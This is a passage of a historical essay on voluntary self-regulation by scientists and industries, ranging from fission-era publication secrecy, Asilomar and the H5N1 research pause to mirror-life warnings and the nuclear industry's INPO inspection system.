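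Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, proposed a more dependable method, in which a committee of the Academy's research council would review sensitive papers before publication. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit chaired the subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors himself. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about, and he usually circulated them to the other members and reported their decision. He told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

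The editors agreed, some with raised eyebrows. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Within weeks the scheme covered all American research on fission. Smyth calls it "purely voluntary" and very successful, but notes that war work soon absorbed most physicists, leaving hardly any papers to review. The parent committee dealt with every field of possible military interest. TIME reported during the war that the Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications.

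Breit's scheme succeeded after Szilard's had failed, although both protected authors' claims to their discoveries. One important difference was that fewer laboratories could wreck Breit's. In 1939 physicists in four countries had to agree, and a single refusal was enough to release the secret. The other laboratories could not compensate by doing more, as firms can in the pollution models. By June 1940 British physicists had stopped publishing and France was collapsing, so an American who held back a paper no longer had much reason to fear that physicists in Paris would publish first.

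The second scheme also had a better review procedure. Szilard had relied on authors to recognise dangerous results, which the Berkeley scientists failed to do. Breit had editors send doubtful papers to people who knew what to look for. His request also came from an Academy committee instead of a few refugees. But the first attempt influenced the second. Wellerstein told Grace that the failed campaign had got physicists thinking about weapons and had created their first serious system for reviewing publications. The state of the war, the membership and the review procedure all changed within about a year, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered most.

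### Whether secrecy misled Germany

The physicists wanted to keep their results from Germany, and Maurer believes they succeeded spectacularly. German scientists abandoned carbon and tried to build a reactor with heavy water, a rare form of water they never had enough of. Maurer thinks they made this choice because they lacked the American results, and that it largely explains why Germany never built a working reactor. Weart says only that publishing the carbon value "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Both accounts rely on a familiar story in which the German physicist Walther Bothe measured carbon's absorption incorrectly in early 1941 and misled his colleagues, an error that an American paper could have corrected.

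Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the wartime reports and rejected that story. They found that the German carbon was too impure to use. A colleague of Bothe's identified the contamination within months. The German army acknowledged it in a February 1942 review but concluded that producing purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues argue that Germany gave up on carbon because of shortages and wartime priorities, not a scientific mistake.

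They do not discuss American secrecy, but their findings weaken the case that it was decisive. A published American figure would have pointed to impurities as the problem, but the Germans already knew this before the army made its decision. It might still have encouraged them to look for better material sooner, so secrecy could have had some effect.

German physicists read the Berkeley paper that was published anyway, so it provides a rough test of how much open publication helped Germany. According to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, the army's 1942 review refers to the paper and describes the new element as promising, but the review's technical chapters show that nobody had worked on the element. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. Germany made so little use of this published clue that it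 might not have made much use of another.

Secrecy also had unintended effects. Weart notes that the British, following French physicists who had escaped to England, also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and that the unpublished measurement might have changed their minds. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fission papers were disappearing from the *Physical Review*. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility and pressed Moscow harder to act.

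### From voluntary review to the law of 1946

Between 1939 and 1943, the American government gradually took over the secrecy that physicists had started. Wellerstein described the stages to Grace: individuals censored themselves, then journals reviewed papers, then civilian officials controlled the information, and finally the army did. The scientists who set up the early arrangements expected them to be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

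Congress made secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new commission power over "restricted data". *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes this as a new and sweeping category. Whole classes of nuclear information became secret from the moment they were produced, and officials released them only after review. Congress also gave the government a monopoly on the materials that fuel reactors and bombs, though it loosened several of these provisions in 1954.

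Physicists could have ignored Breit in 1940, but by 1947 the law required secrecy. The purpose of the secrecy also widened. When congressional investigators and the FBI pursued scientists who had campaigned for civilian control, officials often denied the scientists' lawyers relevant information on national security grounds.

### The five conditions in the fission case

The danger became much more salient between the two attempts. In early 1939 Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb unlikely or distant, and the French were more interested in industrial power. By the spring of 1940 reports had reached Washington that a large part of a research institute in Berlin was working on uranium. Lawrence wrote to Breit that he had changed his mind because the country was "essentially on a war basis". This is good evidence because he wrote it at the time. But shocking events did not always have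 an immediate effect. The Columbia group submitted its papers the day after the invasion of March 1939, and the outbreak of war that September hardly changed American practice.

The fission case lacked the threat of government action, as Loke also notes. Officials repeatedly declined to get involved. When Fermi briefed the Navy in 1939, one of its advisers telephoned another physicist to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. Szilard wanted more official interest than he could get, so he was not trying to escape regulation. When he asked Turner to delay his paper, he even implied that an official effort to withhold such work was under way.

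Only the Columbia and Paris groups were doing the crucial neutron experiments in early 1939, but Fermi and the French each believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem. The French expected to lose the discovery if they waited. The two groups might have found it easier to agree if they had known they were alone. Still, the field's small size did help with communication, since Szilard's circle could reach most of the relevant laboratories through personal friends.

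Journals could control publication effectively only when they covered everyone who might publish. In 1939 the *Physical Review* handled nearly all important American physics papers and was ready to delay them, but the French still published in *Nature*. Breit's system worked in 1940 because the editors cooperated.

Direct testimony suggests that it helps to have credentialed scientists promote a pact. The French physicists later recalled that they could hardly believe in one promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart adds that they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Bohr had agreed to cooperate, but the French heard nothing from him.

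### From Berg's experiment to the 1974 moratorium

Thirty years later, biologists faced a danger from their own experiments rather than from an enemy. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in laboratory rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and carry the viral DNA into people. Berg consulted colleagues, could not rule the danger out, and postponed that part of the work.

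At that stage only one laboratory was holding back. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California in San Francisco developed a simpler way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and many more laboratories could use their method. Boyer described the results in June at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal scientific meetings. The participants voted by a large majority to have the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, write to the National Academy of Sciences about possible hazards. A much narrower majority voted to make the letter public, and *Science* printed it that September.

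The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. David Baltimore, a member, later recalled that they spent the day asking how bad the situation looked, and that most of them did not want to see certain experiments done at all. In July the group published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. It asked scientists around the world to put off experiments that might spread resistance to antibiotics or transfer genes from tumour viruses. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines, and called for an international conference.

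Boyer and Cohen signed the letter, asking others to give up some uses of the method they had invented. Cohen later recalled that before sending laboratories the biological materials they needed, he also made them promise not to perform certain experiments.

Berg and other participants have always maintained that everyone observed the moratorium, and no historian has found a clear violation. But nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence shows only that no breach came to light. Most of the experiments were also on hold for only about seven months, and scientists expected to learn at the conference how to resume.

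### Asilomar and its dissenters

About 150 people, almost all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. A few lawyers and journalists also attended. The organisers, who included Berg, Baltimore, Singer and the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner, proposed to replace the moratorium with precautions based on each experiment's estimated danger. Low-risk experiments would need only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones would need special rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. Scientists would continue to avoid the most dangerous work.

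James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he argued for ending the moratorium without new rules. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that tentative recommendations would become law. Other participants complained, correctly, that the risk estimates were guesses, because nobody had yet measured how well the altered bacteria survived.

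On the last morning, the organisers put their statement to a show of hands. A large majority approved it and a handful of people opposed it. Loke writes that Watson, Cohen and Boyer "voted against the recommendations", but cites no source, and the conference's published statement does not list votes. Watson's opposition in the debate is well documented, but the claim about Cohen and Boyer needs better evidence. Even if Loke is right, all three had earlier signed the call for a moratorium, so they were objecting to these recommendations after supporting the original pause.

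### The guidelines of 1976

An NIH advisory committee started work as soon as the conference ended, and in June 1976 the agency issued guidelines for the research it funded. The Asilomar recommendations were the "backbone" of these guidelines, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its federal funding, whereas a biologist who ignored the 1974 letter would have risked colleagues' disapproval.

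The government adopted the scientists' own rules on recombinant DNA in a milder form than it had adopted nuclear secrecy in 1946, when Congress made secrecy a law that bound everyone. The NIH made following the safety rules a condition of its grants, left private companies free to comply or not, and relied heavily on scientists to write and revise the rules. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 but passed none. Over the next few years, the NIH relaxed its requirements as biologists became convinced that most of the dangers they had first feared were small.

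Even with funding at stake, compliance was not perfect. In 1977 *Science* reported that researchers in San Francisco working on the insulin gene had used biological material that the NIH had not yet certified. This breach came to light under a system with written rules and committees to check compliance. No such system existed in 1974, which is another reason to be careful about claims of perfect obedience that year.

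Local governments also intervened. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do recombinant DNA research at all. The city set up a review board of residents, which met twice a week that autumn and questioned scientists about their plans, while the council threatened a complete ban. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections in addition to the federal requirements, and the council adopted an ordinance in February 1977.

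### The five conditions in the recombinant DNA case

Biologists worried about the risk even though nobody had fallen ill. Their concern came from specific experiments that they or their colleagues were about to perform, and the telephone call of 1971 and the letters of 1973 and 1974 show each step. Loke also mentions the treaty banning biological weapons, which countries began signing in 1972, but this is a weaker explanation because the organisers left biological warfare off the Asilomar agenda. The case suggests that a frightening experiment can be enough to start an effort to limit risks, even without a disaster.

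Evidence of a threat of government action comes mainly from a late stage. In 1974 no law was close to passing, and Berg's group invited a federal agency to write guidelines, which suggests that keeping the government out was not their main aim. Fear of outside intervention is much clearer at Asilomar. On the evening before the final vote, lawyers told the scientists that they could be held liable if someone was harmed. Michael Rogers, who covered the meeting for *Rolling Stone*, reported Berg's warning that if the recommendations looked self-serving, others would impose standards on the scientists.

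This testimony supports Loke's view that participants wanted to avoid rules written by outsiders. It does not show that they opposed all official rules, since they trusted the NIH to listen to them. The threat also seems to have done more to bring about agreement at the conference than to start the effort three and a half years earlier.

The field was small enough for most of its leading researchers to fit in one conference hall. Loke cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought that biologists would find it far harder to reach a voluntary consensus today because their field is larger and more competitive. His judgement is reasonable, though he was a later observer rather than a participant. The new method was also spreading quickly, so the organisers were eager to act before many more laboratories adopted it.

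Gatekeepers played a small part in the moratorium. Three journals printed the 1974 letter, and the Academy's name gave it authority, but no journal announced that it would reject papers from scientists who ignored the request. Cohen came closer to gatekeeping by placing conditions on the materials he shared. The NIH gained strong leverage over its grantees only when it adopted the guidelines, after scientists had already held back.

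Watson was the only signatory of the 1974 letter who already had a Nobel Prize. Berg, Baltimore and Daniel Nathans, who also signed, won theirs later. The signers were still leading figures in this kind of work, and they had something to lose by stopping it. At Asilomar the statement passed despite the objections of two Nobel laureates, so the effort needed the support of some prominent scientists but not all of them.

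### What the critics of Asilomar object to

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge review board, later developed this objection in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). He argued that the organisers reduced a broad social question to a technical one about laboratory safety. They set aside whether people should alter human genes, who would control the technology and how armies might use it. Limiting the question to how to contain a bacterium made molecular biologists the obvious people to answer it.

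Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) compares policy in the United States and Britain and gives more weight to interests. She argues that framing the problem as containment protected scientists' freedom to continue their research. She also doubts that evidence alone explains why controls were relaxed. Biologists came to agree, largely at meetings with few outsiders, that the hazards were small. At those meetings they concentrated on whether one weakened laboratory strain could cause an epidemic, and paid less attention to other organisms and to laboratory workers.

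In 2015, Benjamin Hurlbut was more concerned with how people remember the Asilomar conference. In the usual version, scientists see the future first and warn everybody else, and the law struggles to catch up. Hurlbut argues that this story gives scientists the authority to decide which futures and dangers deserve public discussion. Maurer, who is generally sympathetic to self-governance, is also puzzled by the reverence for Asilomar. If the trucking industry had asked for similar regulation, he writes, journalists would have accused it of trying to "capture" its regulators.

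Berg answered some of these criticisms in *Nature* in 2008. He wrote that the participants had little time and that the uses worrying the critics were still speculative in 1975, when scientists and the public were mainly concerned about safety. He also pointed out that journalists attended the conference and were free to criticise what they heard. Participants could add that they had drawn attention to risks in their own work and delayed experiments that could have advanced their careers.

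Berg's reply convincingly explains why a four-day meeting kept to safety. It is less convincing on control, because a short agenda did not require a guest list made up almost entirely of biologists. The critics have not shown that a wider conference would have made the laboratories safer, but the experience of Cambridge suggests that it could at least have produced additional safeguards without driving the research away. According to Issues in Science and Technology, residents there spent months negotiating rules stricter than the federal ones, and the city later became one of the centres of the biotechnology industry.

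## Later moratoria and publication rules in science

The NIH wrote its 1976 guidelines to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory, and biologists stayed free to publish what they learned from them. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The attacks forced biologists to consider, as the fission physicists had, whether some results were too dangerous to publish.

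### Journals after the anthrax letters

Officials said the attacker was probably an American microbiologist who had got the bacteria from a culture collection. This made people doubt whether they could trust scientists, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 then required federal agencies to safeguard information that was "sensitive but unclassified". Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that scientists feared officials would apply the requirement to basic research. George Poste and Gerald Epstein, two specialists writing about the problem at the time, warned that if scientists did not start discussing controls themselves, others might impose draconian ones.

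In January 2003 a group of editors, scientists and officials met in Washington and drafted the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). They agreed that an editor may occasionally find that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and should then require changes or reject it. The group could not say in advance which information was too dangerous, and left each journal to design its own review.

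Most of the 32 signatories were journal editors, including those of *Science*, *Nature* and the National Academy's journal. The list also has an official from the White House science office, another from the Department of Energy, and Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory had announced a synthetic poliovirus the year before. Rappert calls all 32 journal editors. The effort came after a recent attack and under a plausible threat of legislation, and it had eminent supporters and the cooperation of the most prestigious journals.

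The journals then blocked almost no papers. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after they adopted the policy, three received an extra security review. *Nature*'s publisher received 74,000 biology papers between 2005 and 2008, flagged 28 and rejected none of them on security grounds. Editors have sometimes persuaded authors to remove or change details, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*. But in the best-known disputes, over the 1918 influenza virus, two strains of bird flu and horsepox, *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that journals and their advisers eventually decided to publish.

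Most journals never adopted a policy on dual-use research. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, and *One Study, Two Paths* reports that only 7.7 percent of the 155 that replied had a written policy. One editor seemed to think that a "dual-use" policy meant using two methods of peer review.

These figures could mean that dangerous papers are rare. Authors might also hold back findings before an editor sees them. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said that worries about bioterrorism had led them to change what they studied, whom they worked with or what they shared. But only 16 percent of those asked completed the survey, and people who worry about bioterrorism were probably more likely to answer. In one clear case from 2013, researchers who had found a new botulinum toxin consulted federal agencies and withheld its genetic sequence until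 a treatment existed.

Rappert also blames the review procedures themselves. Editors judge one paper at a time, and a single paper rarely adds much to what is already public. They tend to assume that research will be beneficial, so anyone who objects has to demonstrate a danger. Many of the scientists expected to raise concerns don't know what to look for. Sam Weiss Evans adds in *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World* (Issues in Science and Technology) that most journals lack staff who are trained to assess misuse or have access to information about it.

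Breit's 1940 review committee dealt with a narrow subject, its members understood the danger, and everyone knew which enemy they wanted to keep the results from. The biology editors had as much power over publication as the committee, but they had not agreed on what to refuse. They also became involved only after the experiments were finished, and often after colleagues had heard about them.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

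Conferences do much of the gatekeeping in machine learning because researchers there build careers on conference papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Critics had pointed to biased and intrusive uses of machine learning for several years, and in 2018 a group of computer scientists had proposed that reviewers insist on a discussion of harms. No single accident prompted the requirement, and no government was threatening to regulate AI papers.

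The organisers told authors that they would reject no paper solely because of its impact statement, and that anyone submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences. They could have enforced the requirement more strictly, since a rejected paper can keep a doctoral student from getting a job. Separately, they reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, and they sent a small number to specialist reviewers. Most accepted papers carried a statement. The following year the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects.

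NeurIPS could therefore get thousands of researchers to write a few paragraphs within months, even though the field was large and there had been no disaster or threat. But complying took little effort, and writing about a harm doesn't oblige anyone to prevent it. The case is weak evidence on whether a conference could stop a line of work. An author whom NeurIPS rejected could still have put the paper online the same day, where most colleagues would find it.

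### The rules that synthetic biologists declined in 2006

In May 2006, more than 300 people gathered in Berkeley for the second international conference on synthetic biology, a young field that aims to make living things easier to engineer. Laboratories could by then order long pieces of DNA over the internet, but a 2005 magazine survey had found that only five of twelve suppliers systematically checked whether an order matched a dangerous organism.

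Stephen Maurer and two colleagues at Berkeley proposed that the conference vote on a set of community rules. OpenWetWare's *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity resolutions* preserves a summary of the rules, along with comments from a meeting held at MIT that April. Community members would stop buying from any company that had not adopted the best current screening methods by 1 January 2007. They would affirm a duty to investigate and report dangerous behaviour, and anyone planning a worrying experiment could get advice from a confidential hotline.

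The commenters mostly accepted that there was a problem. They asked who spoke for the community, who would decide what counted as best practice, and how to settle disputes with accused companies. One asked what share of DNA orders the community placed, which mattered because a boycott fails if a supplier can survive on orders from other customers. Maurer answered that nobody needed to invent new standards because most of the industry already screened its orders, and that the boycott would remove the advantage of the few companies that didn't.

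Opposition also came from people who wanted stricter control. Two days before the conference, 38 organisations, including environmental groups and trade unions, called on the scientists to give up self-governance and accept public debate and regulation. ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006) quotes one campaigner's objection to scientists acting as "judge and jury". The scientists could therefore no longer expect a voluntary code to satisfy the field's critics, which removed one reason to adopt it.

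New Scientist's *Synthetic biologists reject controversial guidelines* (2006) reported that the conference decided against the code. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, write that the attendees as a whole never formally voted on the screening proposal. Both accounts can be true if the organisers dropped the vote once they saw that agreement was unlikely, but the case is weaker evidence than a formal vote against the code would be.

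The meeting produced a draft declaration. OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006) supports better screening software and further discussion, and it "encourages" people to avoid companies that do not screen. It no longer included the deadline, the hotline or the duty to report, and it would represent only the participants who chose to sign it.

Several conditions were weak in Berkeley. Nobody had misused synthetic DNA, and a demonstration of the risk came a month too late, when *The Guardian* reported that it had bought a short piece of smallpox DNA by post. Congress had made it a crime in 2004 to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but that mainly worried the companies, which later wrote screening codes. The organisers did have local bans on recombinant DNA in mind. UCSF's *Scientists ponder human impacts synthetic biology*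 (2006) says that biologists in the 1970s did not address the risks until cities had banned the technique. This order is wrong, because the moratorium came two years before the hearings in Cambridge, but the claim suggests that people at the conference associated delay with outside control.

The field was still small enough to meet in one place, but small size alone did not produce agreement. It may have been too new to agree. In 1974, biologists could turn to the National Academy of Sciences to convene them, but in 2006 nobody had an accepted right to call a vote.

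### The pause on bird-flu research

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from person to person. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse. In December the board unanimously recommended that neither journal publish its paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

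The following month, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in a letter to *Science*, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). They agreed not to make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and not to experiment with those that already existed. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that they also defended the research in the letter as safe and important.

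The signatories included the leaders of both disputed projects, the heads of many other leading influenza laboratories, and the Nobel laureate Peter Doherty. This group was much easier to organise than the one in Berkeley, because only specialised laboratories could do the work and a few dozen people could speak for most of them. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* adds that Fouchier and Kawaoka promoted the idea together with Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, so a government adviser helped bring about the voluntary pause. The scientists also knew that officials were reconsidering what they would fund.

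The question of publication was settled long before the pause ended. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured printing the full papers, and in late March the NSABB reversed its position and supported publishing revised versions, one of them by 12 votes to 6. The board cited new information about the risks and benefits. One member complained, in a letter that reached the press, that his colleagues had been looking for a way "out of this difficult situation". The alternative, showing the details only to people who needed them, had run into a practical obstacle because one laboratory was Dutch and no authority could decide who qualified.

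The pause lasted about a year. In autumn 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that researchers should resume wherever their governments and institutions had approved the work. In January 2013 the original 39 scientists and one more declared the pause over. They wrote that it had given governments time to review their policies and scientists time to explain the benefits of the studies, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. The aim of explaining the benefits fits the idea that scientists in a field share a reputation. The whole field was under attack because of two experiments, and a joint pause could calm the public without requiring anyone to give up the research for good.

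Evans argues that scientists accepted moratoria on this research only because they knew the pauses would be temporary. He wrongly describes the H5N1 pause as federal, but his point about duration is persuasive. The biologists of 1974 also stopped work on the understanding that a conference would soon decide how to resume it. A pause with an end date delays each laboratory but leaves its position relative to its rivals much the same, as long as they all stop and restart together.

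When the moratorium on contagious H5N1 bird flu research ended, laboratories in the Netherlands, Canada and China could resume work, but Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported that anyone with American funding had to wait for a decision from the US government. The government had already issued a policy for reviewing dual-use research in March 2012, and in early 2013 it added a special review for funding H5N1 projects.

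In 2014 the Obama administration went further. After accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more contagious among them. *Gain-of-Function Research* also calls this a pause, but scientists had not chosen it and could not end it. Officials lifted it in December 2017 and introduced a new review for the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had written a stricter policy.

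The influenza researchers' voluntary pause did not keep the government out for long, if that was their hope. It may have led to a milder policy in 2013 than they would otherwise have faced, though there is no way to know. Laboratory accidents in 2014 frightened officials into acting, and the researchers did not offer a second pause.

### Heritable genome editing

A change to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. Soon after the gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes practical, leading biologists tried to keep anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In March 2015, David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had helped organise Asilomar, joined the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and others in a public warning. That December, Baltimore chaired an international summit in Washington. Its organisers avoided the word "moratorium" but declared that it would be "irresponsible"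 to proceed with such pregnancies until scientists had resolved questions of safety and society had reached a broad consensus.

The endorsement came from highly distinguished figures, but thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and fertility clinics around the world had the other skills required. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen who was not a leading figure in the field, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child followed. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

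He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans, and some had objected, but none of them raised the alarm in public. Those who knew had no obvious place to report what they had heard, so the supposed advantage of a small field, that its members can watch one another, was little use. The hotline and duty to report proposed in 2006 would have given synthetic biologists a way to report such concerns.

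In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a formal moratorium of perhaps five years, during which governments would pledge not to allow clinical use of heritable genome editing. The signatories included Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, but not Doudna or Baltimore. The call produced no international agreement. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, American start-ups announced that they were working towards edited embryos, one of them with about $30 million from investors.

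It is hard to say how much the scientists' statements have limited heritable genome editing. Very few births from it are known, but about 70 countries prohibit it, and in the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications for it. Any doctor who is deterred may fear prison rather than other scientists' disapproval. The 2018 births do show that an agreement backed by eminent scientists cannot stop a determined outsider when the tools are cheap and a single defection is enough to break it.

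### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses one form of each. Its proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some scientists had considered making one an attractive long-term project.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They argued that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might be unable to control them. They wrote that nobody should create such an organism, and that funders should not pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real. They thought the ability to create one was at least ten years away.

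The call not to build mirror cells was prompted by an argument about the risks, with no accident, alarming experiment or threat of government intervention behind it. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell, still gave up that goal and became one of the paper's lead authors. Scientists, funders and officials discussed the issue at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and at meetings in Manchester and Singapore later that year. They disagreed mainly over how far short of a living cell research should stop, because individual mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

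Szilard had also warned of a distant, abstract danger in 1935, and leading physicists dismissed him. Two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, co-wrote the mirror-life paper with immunologists, ecologists and people who had wanted to create mirror life themselves, so their warning was hard to attribute to ignorance or rivalry. They also published their reasoning at length for others to check, whereas Szilard had wanted secrecy.

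Eminent authors had also backed the 2015 statement on genome editing, so eminent support cannot be the whole explanation. Very few groups were able to pursue a mirror cell, and a handful of conversations could reach most of them. Such a project would also need many years of funding, probably from public agencies or large foundations, which gives those funders a power over it that nobody had over He Jiankui.

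Scientists had little to give up by agreeing, which probably mattered at least as much as either of these factors. A laboratory that renounced mirror bacteria in 2025 was still far from being able to make them, and it could continue most of its research. No company was losing sales. The danger also threatened the scientists, so they stood to gain from one another's restraint.

For the same reasons, the restraint has not faced a serious test. Nobody can yet break the agreement by building a mirror bacterium, and the temptation to build one will grow as the remaining steps get easier. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted in January 2026 that the international community still had no plan for dealing with the risk.

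## Joint safety rules in the nuclear, DNA synthesis and nanotechnology industries

Nobody could yet make mirror bacteria when scientists renounced them. A company that accepts joint safety rules, by contrast, may lose money immediately, when it shuts a power station for repairs or turns down an order that a competitor would fill. The rules also have to last much longer than a moratorium, because they apply for as long as companies run plants and take orders.

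### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and said that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that inspects and grades every commercial nuclear plant in the country.

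Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title echoes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that each operator was "a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain why this description fits nuclear operators but not banks. The public might decide to close every reactor after another accident because electricity can come from other sources, but it couldn't close every bank.

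Rees found that each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before the Three Mile Island accident. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, quotes this finding.

By 2010, INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. They then wrote a report. The visiting employees took what they learned back to their own plants.

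INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites get a 1, and most of the rest get a 2. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 means the plant must shut down, but INPO has not given one since the late 1980s. One chief executive quoted by Rees called the method "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because people who run large utilities are proud and hate to look bad in front of their peers.

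INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found them very tactful, because chief executives were nervous about what a blunt report might do to them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, which James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said made discussions more candid. It also means the public cannot read the reports or learn the grades, so outsiders must take much of INPO's strictness on trust.

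### The insurer and the regulator

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual company owned by the utilities it insures. It covers damage to their plants, decontamination costs and losses from interrupted power production. NEIL's staff may look at the grades at INPO's office, and NEIL charges lower premiums for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight. None has ever left, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly consider cancelling the cover of any that did.

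Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers more than make up for this, for example by inspecting their customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Critics have found insurers that instead set premiums too low to win business. Trout thinks insurers are most useful against catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, and that a specialised mutual with no competitors would work best. NEIL comes close to this description. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

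NEIL is the clearest example of an insurer acting as a gatekeeper, but it mainly insures the utilities' own property. The Price-Anderson Act limits what operators owe to anyone else after an accident. Although an accident that releases a lot of radiation will usually wreck the reactor too, NEIL's premiums reflect the cost of losing the plant and exclude costs to the public, such as evacuating a city.

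The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, is about ten times INPO's size and, unlike INPO, can order a plant to close. The two organisations meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

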